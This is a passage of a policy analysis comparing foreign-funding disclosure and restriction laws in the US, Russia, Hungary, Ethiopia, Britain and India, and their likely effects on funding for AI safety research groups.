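Recent investigations have covered more than missing forms. In September 2026 the Education and State Departments opened cases against Duke University and the University of North Dakota, alleging among other things that they had listed government bodies as private ones. Hunton's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities* reports that investigators asked for tax records, records of research collaborations and details of international talent programmes. So officials do use the register, partly to obtain records it does not contain. Neither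 case has yet revealed a covert funder, but both are only a few months old.

### The 2026 portal and the dispute over names

The Education Department opened a new portal on 2 January 2026. Universities can upload many transactions at once, save drafts and correct earlier reports, and the public can search the results by country and institution. The department estimates that each transaction takes 30 minutes to gather and enter. At that rate, all the transactions for 2025 would have taken about 4,150 hours nationwide, or roughly two years of work for one person. In Higher Ed Dive's *A new site tracks foreign gifts to colleges. Is it misleading?*, Anne Pifer of Huron Consulting Group, which sells compliance services to universities, says accurate reporting remains complex because many offices hold the information. Even if the true figure is several times higher, the paperwork is a lighter burden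 than waiting months for consent.

As of May, the public display showed more than $72 billion from 194 countries to 559 institutions, but no dates or purposes. Sarah Spreitzer of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, complained that readers could mistake decades of money for a single year's. She also pointed out that the display includes Huawei, a Chinese company that universities have taken no money from since the government restricted it in 2019. Some entries suggest that universities report too much out of caution. Rutgers reported $1 from Iran, and Johns Hopkins reported $80 over two transactions.

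An official interested in AI safety would learn little from such a display. A $2 million contract with a British source might pay for research on model safeguards or a study of medieval manuscripts. The public needs to know at least the date, purpose and funder of a payment to judge whether it matters.

The disclosure of funders' names is now the subject of a lawsuit. The portal collects the names, but for years the department treated those of private funders as confidential. In 2023 it said it needed the names to check the reports and that Congress had not intended them to be public. In 2026 it reversed this position, citing national security and arguing that the statute requires publication. Mondaq's *U.S. Department Of Education To Publish Foreign Source Names* (2026) considers the older position closer to the statute's text, which requires a funder's name only for conditional gifts and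 contracts from foreign governments.

The department planned to publish all the names on 15 July but published only 92 that day, all of them entities on US government lists, and tied each one to specific transactions. After several delays, it set 2 October for the rest. The Association of American Universities, which has over 70 members, sued on 1 October and won a temporary order the same day. According to the association's summary, quoted in PJ Media's *Universities Report Billions From Abroad. Now the Fight Is Over the Names* (2026), the judge reasoned that the department had probably acted arbitrarily by breaking six years of written assurances. Townhall's *Judge Blocks Education Department From Releasing Names of Top Foreign Donors* (2026) reported that Judge Tanya Chutkan granted a preliminary injunction on 13 November. Universities must still report the money, and the case has not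 reached a final judgment.

The argument for publishing donors' names is that officials may overlook what a journalist or a rival would notice. The Louis D. Brandeis Center, a legal advocacy group that has sued the department to obtain the names, argues in JNS's *Brandeis Center sues Trump admin for alleged failure to respond* that the public should know whether foreign funders influence teaching and campus life. The universities fear losing donors who gave on the understanding that they would stay anonymous. Both may be right, but the government already has the names, so publishing them would not help the department's investigators. A confidential register could serve national security nearly as well as a public one.

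### The FRONT Act

Section 117 does not cover most nonprofits. The Foreign Registration Obligations for Nonprofit Transparency (FRONT) Act, a 2025 proposal, would require certain tax-exempt groups to register under FARA if they receive funds from a "foreign country of concern". In its February 2026 alert *Congressional Spotlight on FARA*, Wiley Rein listed the act among recent proposals on nonprofits and said that most pending bills to reform FARA had seen little movement.

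The FRONT Act would add a funding test to FARA, which bases registration on agency. An unrestricted Chinese research grant creates no duty to register at present, but under the act the grant alone could require registration. The government would then not have to prove foreign direction, which is the hardest part of any FARA case. The act would also label groups that take no foreign orders as "agents", making the label less useful to the public for identifying groups that do.

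The bill's reach would depend largely on whether money "from" a country includes money from private people and companies there. If it does, an American nonprofit could have to register if a Chinese AI company paid it to test the company's model. Either way, the bill would not affect most known AI safety funding, because that money is American.

A narrower statute, published on govinfo, already requires universities to tell the director of the National Science Foundation about support of $50,000 or more from a source associated with a country of concern. It covers money received "directly or indirectly", so passing a grant through an intermediary should not remove the duty to report it. A low threshold for a few countries probably gives officials more useful security information than a high threshold for all countries, and it produces fewer irrelevant reports.

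### Russia's public label

In 2012 Russia passed a law requiring nonprofits with foreign funding and "political activity" to join a register of organisations "performing the functions of a foreign agent". They also had to undergo extra audits, file extra reports, and put the label on everything they published. In Russian, "foreign agent" strongly suggests a spy. Almost no group registered voluntarily, and in 2014 parliament let the Ministry of Justice add groups without their consent.

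The Russian government had presented the law as similar to FARA, but the ministry did not need to show that a funder had ordered or requested anything. Foreign money in any amount, combined with political activity, was enough.

The law originally excluded science from the definition of political activity, but this did not protect the Dynasty Foundation, which supported Russian scientists and popular science books. Its founder, the Russian telecoms businessman Dmitry Zimin, funded it with his own money, which he kept abroad. The ministry counted this money as foreign funding, treated Dynasty's support for a liberal policy group as political, and added the foundation to the register in May 2015. Zimin refused to spend his money under the label, and Dynasty closed that summer.

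A year later parliament widened the definition to include opinion polls and other sociological research. In September 2016 the ministry listed the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster. Levada stayed open, but it stopped publishing election polls before the presidential vote of 2018 for fear of breaking the law. Memorial documented Soviet repression and kept a large archive on its victims. In December 2021 the Supreme Court ordered the closure of Memorial's main organisation for failing to apply the label consistently.

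These cases show several ways a label can damage research, although they are individual cases and Russia was also suppressing independent groups by other means. Dynasty's scientists lost a domestic funder that the law had reclassified as foreign. The public lost Levada's polls when they would have been most useful. A trivial labelling offence gave the state grounds to close Memorial, an organisation it disliked.

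In 2022 a new Russian law removed the requirement of foreign money and allowed the ministry to list anyone it considered to be under foreign influence, without proof of a payment. A rule introduced for financial transparency can therefore keep its name while coming to cover people who receive no foreign money.

### Why two European courts rejected the transparency argument

In June 2022, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the 2012 law in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia*, a case brought by 73 Russian organisations. It found that Russia had violated their freedom of association, read together with their freedom of expression. The judges accepted that a state may want more transparency about the funding of civil society, but objected to how Russia had pursued it.

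The organisations could not predict when the law would apply. Officials had treated environmental campaigns and human rights work as political, and the term "foreign funding" had no clear limits. The law also treated anyone who took foreign money as acting for foreigners, and an organisation could not rebut this presumption by showing that it chose its own projects. The judges found the label misleading for the same reason, and likely to deter partners and the public. They also found that Russia had not shown why its ordinary reporting rules were inadequate, or why foreign-funded groups needed so many extra audits and such heavy penalties.

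The ruling did not help the organisations inside Russia, because Russia had just left the Council of Europe and refused to comply. The court also ruled against the expanded law in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024).

Hungary's law was much milder. From 2017, associations and foundations had to register if they received at least 7.2 million forints a year from abroad, roughly £20,000 at the time. They had to call themselves an "organisation in receipt of support from abroad" on their websites and publications, and name their larger donors. A court could dissolve a group that persistently refused to comply. Sports clubs and religious organisations were exempt.

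The European Commission took Hungary to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled against the law in June 2020. The judges held that it restricted the free movement of capital and infringed the rights to private life, data protection and freedom of association. They thought the label would create distrust of the groups and discourage foreigners from giving. As in the Russian case, they agreed that transparency can be a legitimate aim, because some organisations have a strong influence on public life. But Hungary's law applied to every group above the threshold, including those with no such influence. Hungary also argued that it was protecting public security, but it needed to show a genuine and serious threat and had offered little beyond the assumption that foreign money is suspect. It repealed the law in 2021.

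EU law protects capital from outside the Union as well as capital moving within it, so a French rule that labelled AI safety laboratories for taking American grants would face the same objections. The Hungarian threshold was so low that the Oxford AI Safety Initiative's two office grants would together have exceeded it if they had fallen in one year. A government would have a stronger case if it required disclosure only from groups that try to influence AI policy, or only about funders it has specific reasons to distrust. Neither court's judgments bind the United States.

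### Ethiopia's cap on foreign funding

Ethiopia went further in 2009 and limited foreign funding. Under its Charities and Societies Proclamation, a group that received more than 10 percent of its income from abroad could not work on human rights, democracy, gender equality, conflict resolution or the justice system. Such a group could still dig wells or run clinics. The government argued that Ethiopians should control and pay for political work in their own country.

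A 10 percent cap on foreign funding is severe in a poor country with few domestic donors. Under the same rule, the laboratory with a $300,000 foreign grant would need at least $2.7 million a year from domestic sources to keep the grant. Few nonprofits with three researchers could raise that much in any country.

*Who Survived? Ethiopia's Regulatory Crackdown on Foreign-Funded NGOs* (2015), by Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash, found that most local human rights groups disappeared after the crackdown. Many of the survivors changed their field of work or "rebranded", describing their work in terms the law allowed. The Ethiopian Human Rights Council, the country's best-known monitoring group, survived but had to close most of its offices.

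The study also found that most "briefcase" organisations, which existed mainly on paper to collect grants, had disappeared too. Supporters of such laws could fairly cite this result, and it may have been a real gain for donors. However, the proclamation also made every group register again, which alone might have removed them. A study of one country cannot separate the effect of registering again from that of the cap, though the cap more plausibly explains why rights groups in particular disappeared.

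Ethiopia's experience suggests that a subject-based cap on foreign funding would hurt AI safety policy institutes most, while technical laboratories might escape it. An institute could easily rebrand its work on regulation as "research on technical standards", and the government would then know less about the field than before. Ethiopia removed its cap in 2019, after a change of leadership.

### What happens to aid after such laws

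In *Do Donors Reduce Bilateral Aid to Countries With Restrictive NGO Laws?* (2018), Dupuy and Prakash tracked aid from foreign governments to 134 countries between 1993 and 2012. Adopting a law that restricted foreign funding of nonprofits was associated with a 32 percent fall in aid in later years, even after controlling for democracy and civil liberties. They concluded that donors cut aid because they had lost the local groups that delivered it, and not because of a general decline in democracy.

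An effect of that size would be serious. A country that received $100 million a year would receive $68 million instead, and some of the lost money would have funded work that the government had no wish to stop. But governments choose when to legislate, which weakens the comparison, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this.

An earlier study by Dupuy, Ron and Prakash, *Hands Off My Regime!* (2016), shows how much that choice matters. Over the same years, 39 of the 153 low- and middle-income countries they examined adopted restrictions. They used event history analysis, which estimates how the chance of adoption changes with a country's circumstances. A one-unit rise in the logarithm of aid, or a little under a threefold increase, raised the probability of adoption by 6.7 percent. The figure was 11 percent when they combined aid with a recent competitive election. They interpreted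 this to mean that leaders who had just survived a close contest saw foreign-funded groups as allies of the opposition.

So these laws tend to follow unusually high aid and tense elections. Aid might have fallen afterwards anyway, either because it was returning to normal or because donors disliked how the government treated its opponents. A yearly democracy score is too coarse to capture all of that. The 32 percent is therefore best read as the fall in aid that accompanied such laws, and the effect of the laws themselves could be much smaller.

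Donors may also change what they fund without leaving. In a working paper, *Are Donors Really Responding?*, Suparna Chaudhry and Andrew Heiss examined restrictions on nonprofits using data from 1981 to 2012. They found that donors reduced their aid but stayed in the country, moved money away from politically sensitive causes and sent more through domestic groups. Total aid figures would hide much of this change. In Ethiopia, the surviving groups moved in the same direction as these donors.

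These results apply only partly to AI safety. The studies exclude rich countries, where most of the field works, and they measure government aid, while most of the field's money comes from private foundations. A foundation can probably redirect a grant faster than an aid ministry can, since it has no treaty or embassy to consider and can hire the same researcher in another country, which would make the fall in funding larger. But few foundations would leave Britain or Canada over a half-yearly form, and most of the laws studied were harsher than that. None of the studies measured whether the laws reduced harmful foreign influence, so a government can use them to estimate the loss of funding but not the benefits.

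### Naming a single funder

Britain tried a much narrower approach on 30 September 2026, when MI5, its domestic security service, published an "espionage alert" about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), a Beijing-based funder of academic research. MI5 said that the institute had very strong ties to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and existed mainly to fund research that improved the ministry's ability to spy. According to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*, MI5 had never before published such an alert on its own.

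The alert strongly advised universities to review their current and planned work with the institute and to find the ultimate source of money in any project with a Chinese partner, but it created no new legal duty. It also recommended the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team, which helps universities assess foreign partners. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, went further in a letter asking university leaders to make sure that staff ended all arrangements with the institute.

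The alert's legal force comes from the National Security Act 2023. Under section 3, a person commits an offence by doing something likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service in activities related to the United Kingdom, if they know this or "ought reasonably to know" it. Before MI5 named the institute, a computer scientist working with it could plausibly have pleaded ignorance. Kingsley Napley's *MI5 Espionage Alert* (2026) explains that researchers can no longer claim to be unaware of the institute's connections. Section 17, which covers taking a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service, is also relevant.

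The alert also revealed that MI5 had identified more than 100 academics with links to Britain who had contributed to projects funded by the institute, which no public register had revealed. The projects' subjects included AI, cybersecurity and steganography (hiding messages inside other data). Infosecurity Magazine's *MI5 Warns Over 100 Academics Helped China's Espionage Plans* quotes MI5's acknowledgement that some of the academics may not have known who was paying for the Chinese project.

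A register of foreign gifts would probably have missed many of these cases. If the institute paid a university in Beijing and a British academic helped with the research unpaid, no foreign money entered Britain. An academic who didn't know who the funder was could not have reported it accurately. The British register of foreign influence would not have helped much either, because its ordinary tier covers political work and the government did not initially place China in the stricter one. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) adds that Britain has no national database of international research collaborations. A 2023 law would let the universities regulator monitor overseas funding for risks to free speech, but that part is not in force.

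Some of the information was public. Bloomberg found a 78-page report on a Chinese government website about a project that the institute and China's national science foundation had jointly funded. The project ran from 2018 to 2021 and built tools to analyse social media and map people's connections. Four founders of Z.ai, now one of China's leading AI companies, had worked on it, according to The Straits Times (*Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute*). It is not clear whether they knew of any link to Chinese intelligence.

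That project's budget was 2.94 million yuan, or about $440,000, shared among three institutions. An American university with an equal share would have received less than $150,000, and Section 117 would not have required it to report the money. Sensitive research can be cheap, particularly in software, so a threshold high enough to spare universities trivial paperwork may also exclude the projects that worry the security services.

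Naming a funder is therefore well suited to cases where a government may be hiding behind a research institute. It places little burden on other researchers, and universities learn exactly whom to avoid. This case is more relevant to AI safety than the Ethiopian or Hungarian evidence, because AI was among the subjects and the harm came from the content and use of the work. A British researcher who studies model safeguards with a Chinese university now has a good reason to ask who else supports the project.

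But the method depends entirely on what the security service already knows. MI5 named one institute, and others like it may remain unknown. The institute already had a second English name, the China Academy of General Technology, and its backers could move the money to a new body. Universities can check a partner's stated funders, but they have no power to inspect accounts in Beijing. The public also has to take much of the accusation on trust, since MI5 released its conclusions without the underlying intelligence. *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026) reported that China rejected those conclusions. If MI5 were wrong about a funder, a small research group could do little to prove it, and most universities would drop the partner long before anyone settled the question.

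## India's system of registration, prior permission and one bank account

India regulates foreign money for nonprofits mainly through the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), which its Ministry of Home Affairs administers. The Act combines registration, prior approval and a requirement to receive foreign money through one designated bank account. It has no exemption for technical research, so an Indian AI safety group that wants a grant from an American foundation has to comply with it.

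Parliament passed the first version of the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA) in 1976, replaced it in 2010 and tightened it considerably in 2020. It enacted the cap on administrative spending and the single bank account in September 2020, but some coverage of a further Bill in 2026 presents them as new. Outlook Business (2026) lists both as "new rules", and India Today NE's *FCRA Bill* (2026) calls the account a proposed arrangement.

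| Rule | Origin |
|---|---|
| Certificate that expires after five years | 2010 Act |
| Prior permission for a named donor and purpose | 2010 Act |
| Designated account in New Delhi | 2020 amendment |
| Ban on regranting | 2020 amendment |
| 20% cap on administration (previously 50%) | 2020 amendment |
| List of permitted purposes, and a minimum level of foreign-funded spending | Rules of 22 June 2026 |
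| Loss of assets when a certificate lapses | 2026 Bill, not yet law |

### What counts as a foreign contribution

Indian Kanoon's *Section 2(1)(h) in The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (2010) defines a foreign contribution as a "donation, delivery or transfer" of an article, currency or security by a foreign source. Small personal gifts are exempt. The money remains a foreign contribution when it changes hands inside India, so a donor cannot avoid the Act by paying through an intermediary in India.

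Foreign sources include the governments, companies, foundations and citizens of other countries. Under the official text on India Code, a subsidiary of a foreign company also counts as a foreign company. A gift from an American AI developer's office in Bengaluru could therefore be foreign money, although a 2016 amendment exempts many Indian companies whose foreign shareholding stays within legal limits.

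Two features of the definition are important for AI research. It covers articles, currency and securities but does not mention services, and an explanation attached to it excludes fees and payments for goods or services that the recipient supplies in the ordinary course of business.

Election candidates, political parties, judges, legislators and anyone who publishes news may not take foreign contributions at all. The ban also covers associations and companies that produce or broadcast current affairs programmes, a rule that has caused trouble for at least one research institute.

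### The certificate and prior permission

An organisation with a cultural, economic, educational, religious or social programme needs a certificate before it accepts foreign money. The ministry investigates applicants and can refuse them, so the certificate is closer to a licence than to an entry in a register. Under the 2020 rules, an applicant must normally have existed for three years and spent Rs 15 lakh (1.5 million rupees, or roughly $16,000) on its main activities in that time. A certified organisation can accept gifts from any number of foreign donors without seeking approval for each one, and it reports on the gifts every year.

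The certificate lasts five years, and the 2020 amendment allows the ministry to investigate again before renewing it. ICNL, an American nonprofit that studies civil society law, has published the amendment's text.

An organisation without a certificate can apply for prior permission, which covers one foreign source, one purpose and a specific amount. The applicant must submit a commitment letter from the donor. Its head may not belong to the donor organisation, and 75% of its governing body must be independent of the donor. These rules could be awkward in AI safety, a small field where a funder's staff sometimes sit on the boards of groups it supports.

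The ministry should "ordinarily" decide either kind of application within 90 days. If it takes longer, it must explain why, but the applicant cannot treat the lack of a decision as approval.

### The three restrictions of 2020

Everyone with a certificate or prior permission must receive foreign money in a designated "FCRA Account" at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi. TaxGuru's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) to open and operate the "FCRA Account"* says the government chose the branch on 7 October 2020, and puts the number of entities in the system at about 23,000. No other money may enter the account. The recipient can move the contribution to another account at almost any Indian bank and spend it from there, according to a summary of the 2020 Bill by PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi nonprofit that analyses legislation. Organisations elsewhere in India do not have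 to visit Delhi, because their local State Bank branch can handle the paperwork.

Before 2020, an organisation with a certificate could regrant foreign money to another that had one. The new section 7 forbids a transfer to "any other person", and TaxGuru's *Analysis of Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Act, 2020* interprets this as ruling out all transfers between Indian entities. Officials had complained, according to reports cited by Outlook Business, that large nonprofits were creating hard-to-track chains of grants. The ban makes the money easier to follow, but it ended a useful service in which a large charity found small groups, checked their accounts and dealt with the foreign donor for them. AI safety funders use regranting for the same reason, and an Indian intermediary could not do this with foreign money.

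An organisation may spend at most 20% of the foreign money it receives in a year on administration, down from 50%, unless the ministry approves more. Rent, accounting and managers' pay count towards the cap. If the organisation mainly does research or training, the pay of staff who collect or analyse "field data" does not count. It is unclear whether this exemption covers researchers who test language models by attacking them, because an official might not treat the data they analyse as field data.

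India's Supreme Court upheld the single-account requirement and the regranting ban in *Noel Harper v. Union of India* (2022) because nobody has an absolute right to receive foreign donations. Any change will therefore probably have to come from Parliament or the ministry.

### The Rules of June 2026

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) took effect on 22 June without a vote in Parliament. They limit each certificate to particular purposes and states. An applicant picks its purposes from a list of 105 and pays Rs 300, about $3, for each additional purpose or state. Organisations that already have certificates must choose their purposes and states by 21 June 2027, according to Mondaq's *FCRA Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026). Singh's *MHA tightens FCRA rules* (2026) reports that a group that spends foreign money outside its approved states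 faces a penalty of 30% of the amount or Rs 1 lakh, whichever is higher.

A technical AI safety laboratory should fit under the educational heading "Research institutions, think-tanks, innovation labs, and academic chairs". A group that campaigns for AI regulation would be harder to place, because the nearest item covers awareness of constitutional rights and civic duties, and that work must be "strictly non-political".

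Any activity missing from the list is now off limits to a registered organisation, but the government still describes the Act as restricting a narrow, defined set of activities that could harm sovereignty, security or public order, in an official release quoted in Asianet Newsable's *JPC to Discuss Foreign Contribution Amendment Bill with Stakeholders* (2026). A second Mondaq article, *FCRA Amendment Rules, 2026: India Revamps The FCRA Regime*, welcomes the list as a way to give organisations a sharper mandate and get money to the intended beneficiaries. But Sriram (2026), in *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a review for PRS, doubts that the ministry had the power to impose it, since the Act names only five broad categories. Even if the list is lawful, it is probably a poor fit for research in a new field, because someone has to guess in advance what researchers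 will want to study.

The Act lets the ministry cancel a certificate, or refuse to renew it, if the organisation has not undertaken "reasonable activity" for the benefit of society. Under the new rule 14A, an organisation meets this test if it has spent at least Rs 10 lakh (about $11,000) of foreign money in the last two financial years. Activities paid for with Indian money do not count. The rule does not expressly make this amount a minimum, but the lawyers on Mondaq and PRS's analyst both treat it as one.

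Sriram (2026), in *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026*, gives the example of a rural library that costs Rs 20 lakh to set up and Rs 4 lakh a year to run. If its foreign donor covers exactly its running costs, the library spends Rs 8 lakh in two years, which is too little to renew its registration. The rule therefore pushes organisations to take more foreign money, although the law is intended to control it. An AI safety group that gradually replaced its American funder with Indian donors would face the same problem.

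The new forms also require an organisation to name the "ultimate donors" when money comes through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor recommends grants. The organisation must list its social media accounts and everything it or its leaders published during the year. Two further provisions could directly affect AI safety groups. An organisation will ordinarily be ineligible if any of its "key functionaries", such as directors or trustees, are foreign nationals who are not of Indian origin, and organisations may spend foreign money only on activities in India.

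### What the certificate counts cannot show

In mid-2026 the ministry's online dashboard showed 14,449 active certificates, 22,498 cancelled and 15,212 expired, so fewer than three in ten were still active. Sriram dates these figures to 15 July in her text, but her footnote gives 6 May as the date PRS consulted the dashboard.

India's total of 22,498 cancelled registrations is not broken down by reason, so it does not show how many organisations misused foreign money. Earlier waves of cancellations mostly involved organisations that had failed to file annual returns. Some of those had probably closed years before, others were active but disorganised, and a few may have been hiding something.

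The expired certificates are also hard to interpret. Nearly 6,000 lapsed at the start of 2022, mostly because the organisations had not applied for renewal. An organisation may let its certificate lapse because its donor left, because the paperwork costs more than the grant, or because it expects a refusal. Only the last two reasons would be evidence of a chilling effect.

The figures also do not measure coverage, because nobody knows how many Indian organisations take foreign money without a certificate or permission. The dashboard omits organisations that never applied, which may be the most important group in a young field such as AI safety. The amount of money received is a slightly better measure of activity. Between 2019 and 2022, 13,520 organisations received Rs 55,741 crore, an average of about Rs 4 crore each, though this average is a poor guide to what a small laboratory receives.

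### The Designated Authority in the 2026 Bill

The government introduced the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill on 25 March 2026, mainly to change what happens to property after a certificate ends. Under the present Act, foreign money and the assets bought with it pass to an official authority if an organisation surrenders its certificate or the ministry cancels it. The Bill would extend this to certificates that end because the organisation did not apply for renewal, the ministry refused it, or the renewal did not arrive before the expiry date, so an organisation could lose control of its assets because of official delay.

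A new Designated Authority would provisionally take over the money and assets. It would return what remained if the organisation obtained a new certificate in time. Otherwise the takeover would become permanent, and the Authority could sell the assets or transfer them to a government department. If foreign money had paid for only part of a building, the Authority would take the whole building, and the organisation would have to apply for the return of any part that Indian money had clearly paid for. The Authority would also have a civil court's powers to summon people and demand documents, according to LiveLaw (2026).

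The Bill reasonably addresses what happens when a charity dissolves. Someone has to look after the clinic or school that donors paid for, and the former trustees may not be the right people. But the Bill extends well beyond defunct charities. Sriram describes a hospital that foreign donors built and Indian donors now support. If the hospital had let its certificate lapse, the Authority could take it over while it was still treating patients. The home minister, Amit Shah, has assured Catholic bishops that the changes will not apply retrospectively, but on Sriram's reading of the Bill they could.

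The rights of appeal are also uneven. PRS Legislative Research's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (2026) notes that anyone could challenge an order of the Authority before a District Judge within 90 days. But neither the Act nor the Bill provides a hearing or an appeal against the refusal to renew, which is the decision that starts the process. Such a refusal could be mistaken. On 25 December 2021 the ministry declined to renew the certificate of the Missionaries of Charity, the order Mother Teresa founded, then restored it about two weeks later. Under the Bill, the Authority would have provisionally controlled the order's foreign-funded homes until the certificate was restored.

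An organisation that uses prior permission would be better off. If it builds a school with a single approved grant and then runs it on Indian money, it has no certificate to renew, so it keeps the school. An AI safety group that expected to buy an expensive server would have good reason to choose prior permission over registration, even though registration is meant for established organisations.

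Other parts of the Bill are milder than current law. The maximum prison sentence would fall from five years to one, and investigators would need the central government's approval before opening a case. The government could also exempt people from the rules on assets. These approval and exemption powers could protect an organisation from local harassment, but they would give ministers more discretion.

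On 12 August the lower house referred the Bill to a joint committee of 31 members under Sanjay Jaiswal, a member of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party. As of 4 December the committee had not reported. According to Republic World's *Parliament's Winter Session From December 21 To 30* (2026), the committee's deadline is the last day of the winter session's first week, and the government is expected to take up the Bill after that.

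The hearings have mostly concerned religion, and none of the reported testimony concerned AI. Christian groups want the government to withdraw the Bill, while organisations linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh, a Hindu nationalist movement, want it stronger (Nair, *JPC likely to submit FCRA Bill report during Winter Session*, 2026). A senior lawyer who did not oppose the whole Bill called its clause on assets "highly arbitrary", and several accountants supported the Bill (Rediff, *Christian groups from NE oppose FCRA bill, seek its scrapping*, 2026). Opposition members have since complained about the minutes and the choice of witnesses, and Jaiswal has accused them of trying to delay the report (Rediff, *Opposition raises transparency concerns over FCRA Bill panel*, 2026).

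### The Centre for Policy Research

The case of the Centre for Policy Research in New Delhi, one of India's best-known think tanks, is the most relevant Indian precedent for an AI policy institute. Tax officials inspected its offices in September 2022. The ministry suspended the centre's certificate in February 2023 and cancelled it in January 2024.

Officials gave Indian newspapers two main reasons. They said the centre had used foreign money to produce current affairs programmes, which the Act forbids. They also accused it of harming India's economic interests by diverting foreign donations to protests and lawsuits against development projects.

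The centre replied that it had complied with the law and cooperated with the authorities. It called the cancellation incomprehensible and disproportionate, and objected that the ministry had equated policy reports on its website with current affairs programming. It had said earlier that the suspension was cutting off its funds and leaving it barely able to function.

Outsiders cannot easily judge the allegation of diversion, because the government has not published its evidence. The complaint about publications looks weak, because the Act's wording fits a broadcaster much better than an institute that posts research papers. But the ministry seems to be increasing its scrutiny of publications. The new annual return has a section for them, with a note that an association must not produce news or current affairs matters "through any mode of mass communication".

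A laboratory that publishes safety test results is fairly unlikely to face this accusation, but an institute that comments on a government's AI bill or explains a recent accident involving an AI system is much more exposed to it. The 2026 Bill would widen the news ban from associations and companies to any "person", which might cover an individual researcher with a newsletter and a foreign fellowship.

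The ministry refused to renew Oxfam India's registration certificate in 2021, and Amnesty International India stopped work after the authorities froze its bank accounts in 2020. Both organisations dispute the allegations against them. These prominent cases don't show how the ministry treats the average recipient, but other organisations have surely noticed them.

### A small AI safety grant

Suppose an American foundation offers $170,000 to an eighteen-month-old nonprofit in Bengaluru that tests the safeguards of language models. The one-year budget includes $70,000 for two fellows, $30,000 for API credits (prepaid access to a developer's models over the internet), $50,000 for a partner at a university, and $20,000 for rent and accounting.

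The nonprofit is too new for a registration certificate, so it applies for prior permission with a letter from the foundation. If one of its trustees is a British citizen who is not of Indian origin, the ministry will ordinarily refuse the application. The nonprofit could replace her, or ask for an exception if the ministry has issued an order that allows one.

The foundation has to pay the university its share directly, because passing the money through the nonprofit would be prohibited regranting. A private university would need its own certificate or permission. Many public universities would not, because a 2020 order exempts bodies that were established by statute, are wholly owned by the government and must be audited by its Comptroller and Auditor General. The nonprofit could perhaps buy a specific service from the university, such as labelling 5,000 model responses, but a service contract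 that was really a grant would be risky. Joint health research would also have to go through a separate government screening.

That leaves $120,000, or roughly Rs 1.1 crore. When a grant under prior permission exceeds Rs 1 crore, the ministry may release it in instalments. Before the next instalment is released, the recipient must spend 75% of the previous one and officials must conduct a field inquiry into the spending. With two equal instalments, the group would first receive $60,000 and could apply for the rest after spending $45,000. It spends $10,000 a month, so the remaining $15,000 would last six weeks. If the inquiry took three months, the group would have no money for the second half of it, and the fellows might well leave.

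The fellows are a permitted expense, and it would be safest to employ them. Scholarships are common under the Act, but a stipend is a payment to another person, so an employment contract is less open to dispute. The work must take place in India, so three months at a laboratory in California would need other funding.

The 20% cap would allow $24,000 for administration, and the budget allots $20,000. But key functionaries' pay also counts as administration. If one of the fellows is a trustee, as founders of small groups often are, her $35,000 in pay would bring administration to $55,000, or 46% of the grant. Unless the ministry had approved the higher figure, the penalty would be 5% of the $31,000 excess, about $1,550. The group could afford this, but the violation could count against it in its next application.

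The nonprofit can buy the API credits with the grant, and its permission should cover them as a research expense. Even if the developer's servers are in Oregon, the activity is probably "carried out in India", because the researchers are in Bengaluru and are only buying a foreign service, but the Rules do not address the point. Alternatively, the developer could donate the credits. The Act clearly covers a donated laptop above a certain value, because a laptop is an article, but access to a model is not obviously an article, a currency or a security. The gift may therefore need no permission, though a cautious group would ask the ministry first.

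A testing contract could fall outside the Act more clearly, for example if the American developer pays the group $60,000 to test a new model and write a report. The exclusion for fees should apply if the price reflects real work and testing is part of the group's ordinary business. A company that sells tests to several customers could show this easily, but it would be harder for a nonprofit that has been funded entirely by grants, particularly if the developer paid far more than the work was worth.

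If the exclusion applies to a contract, the group needs no permission to take the money, and the designated account, the cap and the regranting ban do not apply to it. Tax and foreign exchange rules still do. The same researchers could run the same tests on the same model under a grant or a contract. Under the Act, the ministry would get a detailed record of the grant but no record of the contract, even though the contract might give the foreign company more control over the work.

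### What the single account reveals

The designated account should be judged separately, because a government could require foreign funds to pass through one account without adopting the rest of India's system. Jaiswal told reporters after a consultation in Shillong that the account makes it easier to monitor the source of funds, and officials describe the result as real-time monitoring. Khaitan & Co's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Act, 2020* (2020) attributed a similar purpose to the rule when it was new.

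The branch can see the sender, recipient, amount and date of each payment. Officials can check these details against the recipient's certificate or permission, and can stop money for an organisation whose certificate they have suspended. The record of declared donations is prompt and fairly complete, which is an achievement given that India receives about Rs 22,000 crore (well over $2 billion) in foreign contributions a year. An official could find out in an afternoon which foreign foundations had paid a particular AI institute.

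The single branch is a smaller improvement over the earlier system than it looks, though. Before 2020 each organisation had to receive its foreign money in one account at a bank of its choice, and the banks had to report it to the government, so much of the information already existed, but not in one place. It is also still hard to identify the donors behind payments from intermediaries. In 2026 the ministry added a question about the ultimate donors behind donor-advised funds, which suggests that the bank records did not identify them. The recipient answers this question and may not know who the donors are.

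There is very little public evidence that officials act on information from the account. The ministry does not appear to have published any count of inquiries that began with these records. The number of cancellations does not show whether officials used them either. The government said in 2020 that it had cancelled more than 19,000 certificates between 2011 and 2019. If the dashboard counts them in the same way, only about 3,500 of its 22,498 cancellations came later, and some of those would have happened anyway. The Centre for Policy Research's difficulties began with a tax inspection. The authorities froze Amnesty's accounts shortly before the 2020 amendment took effect, so they evidently did not need a single branch to block an organisation's money. Security services may have used the records in secret cases, but a public assessment cannot give that possibility much weight.

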